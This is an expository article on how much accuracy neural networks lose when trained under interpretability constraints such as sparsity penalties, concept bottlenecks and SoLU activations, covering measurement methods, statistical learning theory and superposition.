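# The accuracy cost of training neural networks to be interpretable

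## What an interpretability constraint is and how its cost is measured

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers. The list computed at a given layer is the network's representation of the input at that layer, and the space of all such lists is the latent space. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how each list is computed from the one before, until the outputs are close to the targets. Ordinary training does not reward representations that a person could read. Individual numbers inside a trained network seldom have a plain meaning, partly because of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

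An interpretability constraint is a penalty, an architecture or a projection that researchers apply during training to make a network's internals easier to understand. It may allow only a few nonzero internal values per input, delete most of the connections, reserve each dimension for one property of the data, or send the computation through a layer of named concepts (a concept bottleneck). Each of these shrinks the set of networks that training can reach. The best network in the smaller set may perform worse than the unconstrained baseline, which is the same model trained with the same data and compute but without the constraint. The cost is the difference in performance, and the figure depends a good deal on how researchers measure it.

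### The general objective

In supervised training every example carries a label, usually from a person, and the network learns to predict it. In self-supervised training the target comes out of the data: the next word of a text, a hidden patch of an image, a second altered copy of the same picture. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, cover both with one formula. An encoder $f$ turns a view $\tilde{x}$ of the input $x$ into a representation $z = f(\tilde{x})$, a second network $g$ predicts a target $T(x)$ from $z$, and training minimises the average over the data of

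$$L_{\text{task}}(g(z), T(x)) + \lambda\,\Omega(z, x).$$

The task loss $L_{\text{task}}$ measures how far the prediction is from the target. Training is supervised if the target $T(x)$ is a label, and self-supervised if it is the input or a masked part of it. The penalty $\Omega$ grows as the representation departs from the desired form. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much that departure counts, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the baseline. A common choice of $\Omega$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $z$, which pushes most of them towards zero. Other penalties act on the network's weights instead of on $z$ and are added in the same way.

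A penalty is a soft constraint, because training can violate it wherever doing so lowers the task loss by more than it raises the penalty. A hard constraint makes violation impossible. For example, a layer that keeps the 32 largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero never has more than 32 active units. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write an objective that can include both a weighted penalty and a hard constraint. They also count the choice of model form, such as a decision tree or a particular architecture, as a constraint. Penalties work with almost any network, but according to *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), they encourage the wanted property only locally and do not guarantee it.

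Penalties also have a practical drawback. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that $\lambda$ sets how much task loss is traded for a lower penalty, but not the resulting level of the property. In their example, a network must have at least half its weights at zero. A search over penalty weights took seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of that target, while a method that adjusts the weight during training can do it in one. They accept that a penalty may suit a soft preference better than a constraint does, and interpretability is often a soft preference. But two papers that both report "$\lambda = 0.01$" may have imposed very different amounts of interpretability.

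Both devices differ from post-hoc methods, which explain a model after it has been trained. A post-hoc method leaves the network unchanged and so does not reduce its accuracy, but the explanation only approximates the network's computation and can be wrong. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey from the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Gao, Meng and colleagues distinguish intrinsic from post-hoc interpretability by whether the interpretable parts lie on the path of computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. They sort the current designs that pass this test into five families, which can overlap.

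| Family | What the designer builds in | Cost that Gao and colleagues expect |
|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Operations with an explicit form, such as a sum of one curve per input variable | Less expressive power, less efficient training |
| Concept alignment | Latent variables that match human concepts | An "alignment tax" on capacity, or extra labels |
| Representational decomposability | Separate subspaces for separate factors | Lost flexibility, or heavy supervision |
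| Explicit modularization | Distinct modules and a router that picks among them | Harder optimisation, more complex routing |
| Latent sparsity induction | Few active units or few connections in an otherwise standard network | Harder optimisation, possibly less expressive power or robustness |

Most of these designs have had their tests at small or moderate scale only, which the survey lists among the field's open problems.

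### Accuracy, loss and compute

The simplest measure of the accuracy lost to a constraint is the accuracy gap, which is the baseline's accuracy minus the constrained model's, in percentage points. The gap is easy to misread when the baseline's accuracy is near 100%. If accuracy falls from 99% to 98%, the gap is only one point, but the number of errors doubles. The same one-point gap between 60% and 59% raises errors from 40 to 41 per hundred, or by 2.5%. The relative rise in error is the gap divided by the baseline's error rate, so a constraint that produces a small gap on an easy benchmark may have undone much of the most recent improvement there.

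Self-supervised training produces a representation but no label predictions, so researchers need another step to measure accuracy. They usually train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier that takes the frozen encoder's output $z$ as input, on a labelled dataset and report how often it is right. The probe's accuracy reflects only the label information that a weighted sum of $z$ can recover, which may be less than $z$ contains. A constraint might therefore preserve all the information about the label and still lower the probe's score, because that information is now encoded nonlinearly. It might also raise the score without adding information.

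Researchers also use probes to test whether a concept is present inside a network. As Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a successful probe shows that information can be decoded from the network, but doesn't prove that the network uses it.

For language models, the more common measure is the loss gap, which is the constrained model's loss minus the unconstrained model's. The loss here is cross-entropy, the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the word (or word piece) that came next, measured in nats. A gap of 0.1 nats means that the constrained model gives the correct continuation about 10% less probability, in the geometric average. Because loss changes smoothly while accuracy changes in jumps, small declines in performance show up in the loss earlier. Even a perfect model could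 not bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) explains. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) calls this minimum the irreducible loss and the remainder, which better models can still remove, the reducible loss.

The third measure, the compute multiplier, is how many times the baseline's training compute the constrained model needs to reach the baseline's loss. It is used because a gap of 0.02 nats means little to anyone who does not train language models. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) defines the multiplier by fitting a curve of loss against compute for each of two architectures and comparing the compute at which each curve reaches the same loss. In that paper, a value of 1.25 means that the standard transformer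 needs 1.25 times the compute of the new variant. With an interpretability constraint, the constrained model is normally the one that needs more compute.

The conversion from loss to compute rests on a regularity. Over a wide range, loss falls with training compute $C$ roughly as

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\gamma},$$

with $E$ the irreducible loss. Say that a constraint raises the reducible part by a fraction $\delta$ at every budget. To get back to the baseline's loss the constrained model must increase its compute by a factor $m$ for which $(1+\delta)\,m^{-\gamma} = 1$, so

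$$m = (1+\delta)^{1/\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.05$, a 2% rise in reducible loss gives $m = 1.02^{20} \approx 1.5$, so an increase in loss that looks negligible corresponds to about 50% more compute.

The answer depends heavily on $\gamma$, though, and 0.05 is probably too low for this use. That familiar value comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which predicted an exponent of about 0.054, but its law describes total loss, with no floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares published exponents and finds that nearly all are close to 0.05 when total loss is fitted without a floor. The widely used 2022 fit by Hoffmann and colleagues has a floor of 1.69 and gives an exponent of about 0.154 for the reducible loss alone. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) also notes that leaving out the floor can understate an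 exponent by more than a factor of two. With an exponent of 0.154, the same 2% rise in reducible loss corresponds to a factor of only 1.14.

People usually quote the rise in loss as a percentage of the total loss, in which case the multiplier depends on how far the loss is from the floor. With a floor of 1.69 and an exponent of 0.154, a 2% rise at a total loss of 2.5 is 0.05 nats, or about 6% of the reducible part, and the multiplier is again about 1.5. At a total loss of 2.0, the same percentage rise is 0.04 nats, or about 13% of the reducible part, and the multiplier is 2.2. A fixed percentage rise therefore gives a larger multiplier when the baseline is better, which is another form of the ceiling effect in the accuracy gap.

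A single multiplier may not hold at every scale. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) derives a constant multiplier for its two architectures only by assuming that their scaling laws share the same exponents. Chen and colleagues found architectures whose exponents differ. One had a 1.55-fold advantage over a standard transformer at $10^{20}$ operations and a 1.8-fold advantage at $1.2 \times 10^{21}$, and the fitted curves project a 2.7-fold advantage at $10^{25}$. The multiplier for an interpretability constraint could also rise or fall with scale, so a multiplier from small models is a weak guide to large ones unless scaling curves have been fitted for both the constrained and unconstrained models.

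Small gaps in loss also make the estimated advantage sensitive to the floor chosen for the fitted curve. *LeRoPE* (2026), a paper on how transformers encode word positions, measures loss differences of 0.003 to 0.010 nats. Any floor between 0.3 and 1.0 fits its baseline curve with an error below 0.006 nats, which is comparable to the noise between runs. Across that range, the estimated advantage at the largest model size moves from 0.98 to 1.12, and 0.98 is impossible because the new encoding had the lower loss at every size. A multiplier of 1.05 from a fitted curve therefore deserves little trust unless it has been recalculated with other plausible floors.

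### What a fair comparison requires

The baseline and the constrained model should have the same size, training data and compute, and should be tuned with equal care. These requirements can conflict. A concept layer adds parameters, and a network whose weights are mostly zero is much smaller if the researcher counts only the nonzero ones. Madsen and colleagues trained language models in pairs, with and without a concept module, using the same data, optimizer and schedule. They gave the models with the module slightly higher compute targets because, at the smallest sizes, the module is larger than the rest of the network. This choice is reasonable, and they disclose it. If a paper holds size fixed but doesn't mention compute, readers can't tell whether compute was matched too.

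Tuning is easier to neglect. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* includes a comparison of two optimizers, Muon and AdamW. Early studies found that Muon saved a little over 10% of compute, but later work that scaled weight decay properly with model size put the saving at 30 to 40%. An error of that size would hide most of the costs that an interpretability constraint is likely to have. A constrained model that inherits the baseline's learning rate may look worse than it is, while one that uses the best of twenty values of $\lambda$ may look better than it is, because the baseline never got a similar search. For this reason, Chen and colleagues fit a separate training recipe for each architecture.

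The final loss also depends on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. In *LeRoPE*, the loss at 217 million parameters varied by up to 0.002 nats between seeds, so a difference of that size from a single pair of runs could be due to chance. *LeRoPE* therefore repeated the comparison under three seeds, using the same seed for both models each time, which cancels part of the noise.

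Results from a single task are also weak evidence. Li and colleagues kept one constraint fixed, changed only the task loss, and scored how well the learned dimensions correlated with the true factors behind a set of synthetic videos. The score was 0.36 with a contrastive loss (telling the matching item from other candidates), 0.25 with plain reconstruction and 0.08 with masked reconstruction. On images the range was narrower, from 0.38 to 0.62. These scores measure what the constraint achieved, not how much accuracy was lost, but they suggest that a constraint's effect depends on the task it is paired with.

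### Interpretability is measured by proxy

There is no agreed unit for how much easier a constraint makes a network to understand. Rudin and colleagues doubt that interpretability has a single best definition and expect the measure to vary with the domain. In practice, researchers count active units per input, connections in the circuit that performs a task, or levels in a decision tree. They also compute disentanglement scores, which measure how closely single dimensions follow single factors in the data, or ask people to rate whether a unit has a clear meaning. Gao and colleagues write that sparsity, modularity and disentanglement "do not reliably reflect human interpretability or task relevance". Rudin and colleagues point out that an image classifier that looks at only a few pixels is extremely sparse, but nobody would call it understandable. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*,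 by the blogger hisku, gives the example of a neuron that fires on exactly one arbitrary word piece, which would score perfectly but be of no use to a reader. Human ratings come closer to the goal, but an explanation can persuade a rater and still misdescribe the computation.

A small loss of accuracy may only mean that the constraint is weak. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, any penalty has almost no effect on accuracy. A claim that a method "preserves accuracy" is therefore incomplete unless it comes with the level of interpretability reached, and preferably with results at several levels. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) treats finding the best-performing model at a given level of interpretability as a basic problem of the field. Solving this problem at every level gives a frontier, a curve showing the best attainable performance for each measured level of interpretability. The accuracy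 cost of a constraint is then the slope of this curve rather than a single number.

Researchers usually trace the frontier by training with many values of $\lambda$, which can miss parts of it. Ramirez and colleagues give a small example: minimise $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below some level between 0 and 1. The solution lies inside the interval, but no fixed penalty on $\sin x$ produces it. Every weight below 1 puts the minimum at $\pi/2$, where the constraint is violated, and every weight above 1 puts it at 0, where the constraint is met with room to spare but the objective is at its worst. Where a frontier is non-convex like this, a sweep over $\lambda$ jumps from one side of the non-convex region to the other, so a moderate constraint with a moderate loss of accuracy looks unattainable when it is not.

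## Why a constraint can lower accuracy, and when it need not

Requiring a network to be interpretable restricts training to a smaller set of models, and the best model in that set can be no more accurate than the best model in the full set. But the constraint can also help accuracy. Training picks the model that does best on a limited sample of data, and a smaller set offers fewer chances to pick one that does well on that sample but poorly on new data. Whether accuracy falls depends on which effect is larger.

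### Approximation error and estimation error

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, formalize this without defining interpretability. They suppose that someone has judged each model in a class $\mathcal{H}$ to be interpretable or not, and write $\mathcal{H}_I$ for the subset judged interpretable. If $\mathcal{H}$ is a set of decision trees, $\mathcal{H}_I$ might be the trees below some depth. If $\mathcal{H}$ is a set of neural networks, $\mathcal{H}_I$ might be those without a hidden layer, which are linear. The judgement may depend on the task and the audience, but not on the training data. Ordinary training is then empirical risk minimization, which chooses the model in $\mathcal{H}$ that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. Training under the constraint uses the same criterion to choose from $\mathcal{H}_I$.

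Let $R(h)$, the risk of a classifier $h$, be the probability that it mislabels a new example, and let $\hat{h}$ be the classifier that training picks from $\mathcal{H}$. Its risk has two parts:

$$R(\hat{h}) = \underbrace{\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat{h}) - \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

The approximation error is the risk of the best classifier in the class, and more data cannot reduce it. The estimation error is the extra risk that comes from having chosen on the basis of a finite sample. If $\hat{h}_I$ is the classifier that training picks from $\mathcal{H}_I$, the effect of the constraint is

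$$R(\hat{h}_I) - R(\hat{h}) = \Delta_{\text{approx}} - \Delta_{\text{est}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{approx}}$ is the rise in approximation error and $\Delta_{\text{est}}$ is the fall in estimation error. Multiplied by 100, the left-hand side is the accuracy gap. The constraint hurts if $\Delta_{\text{approx}}$ is larger than $\Delta_{\text{est}}$, makes no difference if they are equal, and helps if $\Delta_{\text{approx}}$ is smaller.

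$\Delta_{\text{approx}}$ is never negative, because $\mathcal{H}$ contains everything in $\mathcal{H}_I$. $\Delta_{\text{est}}$ can be negative, but there is a reason to expect it to be positive. Let $G$ be the largest difference between training error and risk for any classifier in the class. The risk of $\hat{h}$ is at most its training error plus $G$. Its training error is no higher than that of the classifier with the lowest risk, whose training error is at most its risk plus $G$. The estimation error is therefore at most $2G$. Since $\mathcal{H}_I$ is a subset of $\mathcal{H}$, its $G$ is no larger, so the constraint can lower this limit but cannot raise it.

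When there is far more data than the class needs, both estimation errors are close to zero, and the constraint lowers accuracy by whatever it adds to the approximation error. This increase is close to zero if $\mathcal{H}_I$ contains a classifier about as good as the best in $\mathcal{H}$. With a moderate amount of data, the fall in estimation error may match or exceed the rise in approximation error. The constraint then acts as a regularizer, a restriction that improves accuracy on new examples by preventing the model from fitting noise. Dziugaite and colleagues use this to explain how papers reporting that interpretability lowers accuracy and papers reporting that it doesn't can both be right about their own data.

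The rise in approximation error can be small on average but large on difficult inputs. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of decisions about kidneys from deceased donors, compares interpretable rules with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees and is hard to trace. Where both of the study's interpretable models certified a decision, following the rules raised the average decision cost by 4.8%. Where only one did, the increase was 20% or 28%, depending on which model it was. Kidneys certified by only one model made up 14.2% of the test set but accounted for about two thirds of the additional cost.

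### How the balance shifts with the amount of data

For a class with a finite number $|\mathcal{H}|$ of classifiers and $n$ training examples, $G$ is with high probability no more than about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}|}{2n}},$$

leaving out a small term for the confidence level. Suppose that a constraint cuts the class from $2^{100}$ classifiers to $2^{20}$, so that 20 bits are enough to specify a model that used to take 100.

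| Training examples | Bound on $G$, $2^{100}$ classifiers | Bound on $G$, $2^{20}$ classifiers | Fall in the limit $2G$ on estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.186 | 0.083 | 0.206 |
| 100,000 | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.021 |

If the same constraint raised the approximation error by 0.05 (five percentage points) and the bounds were the actual errors, the constraint would improve accuracy by about 16 points at 1,000 examples and lower it by about 3 points at 100,000. It would break even near 17,000 examples.

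These bounds are upper limits that hold for any distribution of data, so the true estimation error can be much smaller. For neural networks they are usually useless. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ settings, and with 50,000 training examples the formula gives about 15, although no error rate can exceed 1. Such networks often do well on new examples anyway. Dziugaite and colleagues note that a class may be enormous in general and still have a small effective capacity on the data at hand, in which case a constraint has little estimation error to remove. The example is therefore a guide to the direction of the effect, but it cannot predict the break-even point for a real network.

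A smaller class can also have no advantage even with little data. The square-root formula describes slow convergence, but if some classifier in the class makes no mistakes, the estimation error shrinks faster, roughly as $\ln|\mathcal{H}|/n$. In the example with 1,000 training examples, the limit for the large class would then be about 0.07. If the constraint removes every perfect classifier, the small class keeps the slow rate, and its limit is $2 \times 0.083$, or about 0.17. The small class then has a higher limit on estimation error as well as a higher approximation error. Dziugaite and colleagues give the general form of this argument, which suggests that constraints are least likely to offset the approximation error they add on tasks where the unconstrained baseline is already almost perfect.

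### The cost of finding an interpretable model

The argument so far has assumed that training finds the classifier with the lowest training error. When it doesn't, the result has an additional error, called the optimization error. A constraint can increase this error even if the approximation error does not change.

Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with a standard result about logical formulas. Take $n$ yes-or-no inputs and a rule made of three lists of conditions, which answers yes if every condition on at least one list holds. A person can read such a rule, and there are few enough possible rules of this form that the number of examples needed to learn one grows only in proportion to $n$. But no efficient algorithm can always find one unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem becomes easy if the algorithm may return a different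 kind of rule. Any three-list rule is equivalent to a single list of conditions that must all hold, each of the type "this or that or the other". An algorithm can find a suitable list quickly, but it needs more examples (on the order of $n^3$), and the list may be far too long to read, since 20 inputs give up to 64,000 conditions to choose from.

The two forms describe the same function, so the readable one is no less accurate in principle. But it is harder to find, so in practice the search either takes more computing time or ends with a worse model when time runs out. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for sparse decision trees, produced much sparser trees than the usual method but took up to a hundred times as long. Neural networks are trained by gradient descent, which isn't guaranteed to find the best network even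 without a constraint. Part of a measured accuracy gap may therefore arise because training missed a more accurate interpretable network that does exist. Better training methods could close that part.

### Sparse predictors on a disentangled representation

A constraint adds no approximation error if the truth already has the form the constraint requires. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023) work out an example in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, using a linear predictor trained on a frozen representation. They call the representation disentangled if each dimension equals one of the true factors behind the data, up to order and scale. In a linearly entangled representation, an invertible matrix $L$ mixes the factors. An unconstrained linear predictor makes the same predictions from either representation, because its weights can undo the mixing.

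The disentangled and mixed representations can give different accuracy once the predictor may use only a few dimensions. Suppose the label is $3z_1$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent factors of equal variance. On the disentangled representation, a predictor limited to one dimension can predict the label exactly. Rotating the representation by 45 degrees gives the dimensions $u_1 = (z_1+z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $u_2 = (z_1-z_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The label becomes $\tfrac{3}{\sqrt{2}}(u_1+u_2)$, which depends on both dimensions, so a predictor limited to one can account for only half the variance. In general, if $W$ is the true weight matrix and $L$ is the matrix that mixes the factors, the best weights on the mixed representation are $WL^{-1}$. Multiplying by $L^{-1}$ usually makes zero entries of $W$ nonzero, unless $L$ only reorders and rescales the factors.

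Limiting the number of dimensions therefore reduces estimation error on both representations, because there are fewer predictors to choose from. On the disentangled representation, it does this without raising approximation error, but only when the true task is sparse, meaning that few of the factors matter for it.

A simulation by Lachapelle and colleagues shows how large the benefit can be. They generated 100 correlated factors and a noisy label that depended on a chosen fraction of them. They then made an entangled version by multiplying the factors by a random rotation, and fitted two linear regressions to each version. One had an L1 penalty, on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The other had an L2 penalty, on the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks all the weights but rarely sets any to zero.

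With five relevant factors and 25 training examples, L1 regression on the disentangled factors reached an $R^2$ above 0.5, meaning it accounted for more than half the variance of the label in new data. The other three combinations of penalty and representation scored close to zero, and L1 on the entangled factors did worst. L1 needed 50 examples to reach its best score on the disentangled factors and 150 on the entangled ones. With the L2 penalty, the representation made no difference, because a rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. The advantage of L1 on the disentangled factors shrank when 80 of the 100 factors mattered, and all the methods performed similarly once there were enough examples.

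This is clear evidence that a constraint can raise accuracy, but the conditions were favourable. In the simulation, the regression used the true factors, which a real network would have to learn, and learning them might itself lower accuracy. Lachapelle and colleagues also prove that training one encoder on many labelled tasks, each with a sparse predictor, can produce a disentangled representation. The proof assumes infinitely many tasks that draw on sufficiently varied subsets of the factors. On *mini*ImageNet, an image benchmark with at most 25 labelled examples per task, the true factors are unknown and the constraint did not raise accuracy, which stayed about level up to roughly 30% sparsity in the predictors and then declined.

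### Many good models, and perhaps a simple one among them

Lachapelle's result requires the researcher to know what form the truth takes. Another reason to expect little loss of accuracy, even without that knowledge, is that very different models often predict about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all models in a class whose training loss is within some tolerance $\theta$ of the lowest. The Rashomon ratio is this set's share of the class. If the set is large, they argue, it probably contains a model simple enough to interpret.

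Their first theorem assumes that at least one model in the simple class has a true risk within $\gamma$ of the best model in the complex class. Then, with high probability, the lowest training error in the simple class is at most the risk of that best complex model, plus $\gamma$, plus a small sampling term (about 0.04 for 1,000 examples at 95% confidence). Because the simple class is small, its training error is also a fairly reliable guide to its error on new data, so the researcher can search the simple class alone and lose little accuracy. But nobody can check the assumption in advance, because it concerns true risk.

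To connect the guarantee with the size of the Rashomon set, Semenova and colleagues first assume that the simple class is a random sample of the complex one. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, the guarantee holds with 99% probability for a sample of 526. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must contain 5,156. They concede that the example is artificial, since nobody chooses simple models at random. In a later theorem, they instead assume that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model close to it, and that the loss is smooth, so that similar models have similar losses. Under these assumptions, a large enough Rashomon set contains many simple models.

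They tested for the effect on 38 classification datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly tabular data, and ran five standard algorithms on each, from logistic regression to gradient-boosted trees. They estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees of depth seven, with a tolerance of five percentage points. Where the ratio was largest, all five algorithms came within about 5% of one another in training performance, and their results carried over to new data. Some datasets with small ratios also gave similar results across algorithms, so similar results don't guarantee a large ratio. The practical advice is to run several standard methods first, because a search for an interpretable model is more likely to be worthwhile if they perform about equally.

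Two details limit how well this supports the claim that interpretability does not lower accuracy. The "large" ratios were on the order of $10^{-37}$ percent, so a randomly drawn simple class would need more than $10^{39}$ members to be likely to contain a good model. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that simple models approximate complex ones well, which is most of what a sceptic would question. The five-point tolerance is also generous, since it can double the errors of an accurate baseline.

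Extending the result to images or language is harder still. Most of the 38 datasets had 15 to 25 features, and people usually choose the columns in a table because they seem relevant. A pixel has no such meaning by itself, and a short rule about individual pixels is unlikely to recognise a dog in varied photographs. The network has to construct useful features first, and much of its complexity goes into doing so. One dataset did consist of images, but the task was only to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Semenova and colleagues also warn that depth-seven trees may be a poor stand-in for other models on image data. Measuring the ratio directly in a neural network is also a problem, because many settings of the weights compute the same function, which can inflate or deflate the volume. Simple, accurate models of images or text may still exist, but the evidence from tables gives little reason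 to expect them, so each constraint needs its own tests on such data.

### Is the trade-off an artefact of design?

Recent theoretical papers disagree about whether the accuracy cost is inherent. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats it as fundamental because an interpretable model can represent fewer functions, an argument that concerns only approximation error. The paper adds that how much this matters depends on the problem. *The Standard Interpretable Model* instead calls the trade-off "an artefact of model design".

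Its formal argument begins by conceding the loss. Let $Z$ be the input to the model, $C$ the concepts computed from it, $\hat{Y}$ the prediction made from the concepts, and $Y$ the true label. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing cannot add information about the label, so

$$I(Y;\hat{Y}) \le I(Y;C) \le I(Y;Z).$$

The first inequality is strict if the permitted form of prediction is too simple for the task, for example when the label depends on the square of a concept but the model must be linear. The second is strict if the concepts omit relevant information. The quantities in both inequalities are defined over the full data distribution, so they don't include estimation error or the benefit a constraint may bring on a small sample.

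Losing information does not always lower accuracy. Suppose that, given the full input, the probability of a disease is 95% for half of a group of patients and 65% for the rest, while given only the concepts it is 80% for everyone. Both models predict the disease for every patient, so they are equally accurate, but the concept-based model has a higher cross-entropy loss.

To recover what the concepts miss, *The Standard Interpretable Model* adds a second path:

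$$f(z) = F(c(z)) + r(z),$$

where $F$ is the interpretable predictor and $r$ is an unrestricted network, called the residual. If the two train together, $r$ may pick up an easy cue, such as the texture of an apple, and leave $F$ with little to learn about shape and size. The remedy is to train $F$ on its own loss and to block the gradient of the residual's loss from reaching it. Switching off $r$ after training then leaves exactly the interpretable model that separate training would have produced. A convenient consequence is that if the combined model matches the unconstrained baseline, the drop in accuracy when $r$ is switched off equals the accuracy gap.

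With enough data and a flexible enough $r$, the combined model can use everything in the input, so the constraint no longer has to lower accuracy. But this doesn't show that the trade-off has disappeared, because $r$ breaks one of the paper's own conditions for interpretability, which is that the output should depend on the input only through the concepts. Information can reach the output through $r$ without passing through the named concepts, which makes $r$ a side channel, and any accuracy it restores comes from a part of the model that nobody can interpret.

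## Sparse activations

An activation-sparsity constraint lets only a few of a layer's units be nonzero for any one input, whereas weight-sparse transformers restrict the connections between units. If few units can be active at once, each should come to represent one recognisable thing, and a person studying the network has less to keep track of. But ordinary networks seem to benefit considerably from letting many features share the same units, so a constraint that prevents this should lower their performance.

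### Why features share dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that helps with the task, such as a floppy ear in a photograph or a mention of a particular person in a text. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data to find out what happens when there are more features than dimensions. The input is a list $x$ of $n$ features, each of which is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m < n$ hidden dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

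$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

$W$ is a matrix of weights, $b$ is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the squared error $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

The smallest case has two equally important features and one hidden dimension. With $W = (1, 0)$, the dimension represents only the first feature, and the network drops the second. With $W = (1, -1)$, the dimension represents both, because $h = x_1 - x_2$ is positive when only the first feature is active and negative when only the second is.

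Let $p = 1 - S$ be the probability that a feature is active. With a dedicated dimension, the network rebuilds $x_1$ perfectly, but its best output for $x_2$ is the average, so the expected loss is the variance of $x_2$, which is $p/3 - p^2/4$. With a shared dimension and $b = 0$, it rebuilds both features perfectly as long as they are not active together. If $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0$, for example, then $h = 0.8$ and the outputs are $\text{ReLU}(0.8) = 0.8$ and $\text{ReLU}(-0.8) = 0$. When both are active, which happens with probability $p^2$, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values, so the expected loss is $p^2/3$.

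| Probability that a feature is active | Loss, dedicated dimension | Loss, shared dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing a dimension is worse when both features are always active, but it becomes better once $p$ falls below 4/7. At $p = 0.01$, the dedicated dimension has about 100 times the loss of the shared one. Sharing is the simplest form of superposition, and it depends on the ReLU. Without the ReLU, the network in the example would output $-0.8$ for an absent feature, and sharing would never be worthwhile.

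Larger networks behaved the same way. With five features and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features when all five were always active. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The amount of superposition also depends on ordinary training settings. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that in similar toy models with 1,000 features, adjusting weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, is a good way to change the amount of superposition. How much superposition a constraint has to remove may therefore depend on the weight decay used for the unconstrained baseline.

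Many features of language are extremely rare. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example: their names probably make up fewer than one in a million word pieces, yet language models have learned about some of them. They therefore expected that removing superposition from a real model would be fairly achievable but would greatly reduce its performance. Their toy models don't provide an estimate of this loss, because the task was mostly to copy the input and the features were independent by design, unlike those of real text.

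A drawback of superposition is that unrelated features can interfere with each other. In the two-feature network, raising $x_2$ by 0.1 can lower the output for $x_1$ by 0.1. An attacker can exploit this interference with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. In the toy models, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. A constraint that removes superposition might therefore reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs but improve it on adversarial ones. Elhage and colleagues caution that adversarial examples also have good explanations that don't involve superposition.

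### L1, top-k and SoLU

The simplest constraint is the L1 penalty, here applied to a layer's activations:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i |h_i|.$$

A sparsity penalty on activations eliminated superposition in the toy models but increased the loss. The penalty also shrinks the activations that remain nonzero, which can hurt performance without making the network easier to interpret.

Top-k selection leaves the size of the surviving activations alone:

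$$\tilde{h}_i = \begin{cases} h_i & \text{if } |h_i| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A unit outside the top $k$ gets no training signal from that input, so a unit that is never selected stops learning.

The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes units compete without a fixed limit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, used it to replace the usual activation function in transformers, the standard architecture for language models:

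$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

The activation function multiplies each value by its softmax weight, so large values suppress small ones. The input $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ becomes about $(3.8, 0, 0, 0)$, nearly unchanged, while $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ shrinks to a quarter in every position. The function therefore weakens a feature spread over many units much more than one that has a unit to itself. An L1 penalty would be the same for both inputs, because the entries of each add up to 4.

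### SoLU and the return of hidden features

Models that used SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. To match an ordinary model, a SoLU model would have to be roughly 1.4 to 2 times as large, which would increase training compute by about the same factor if the amount of data stayed the same.

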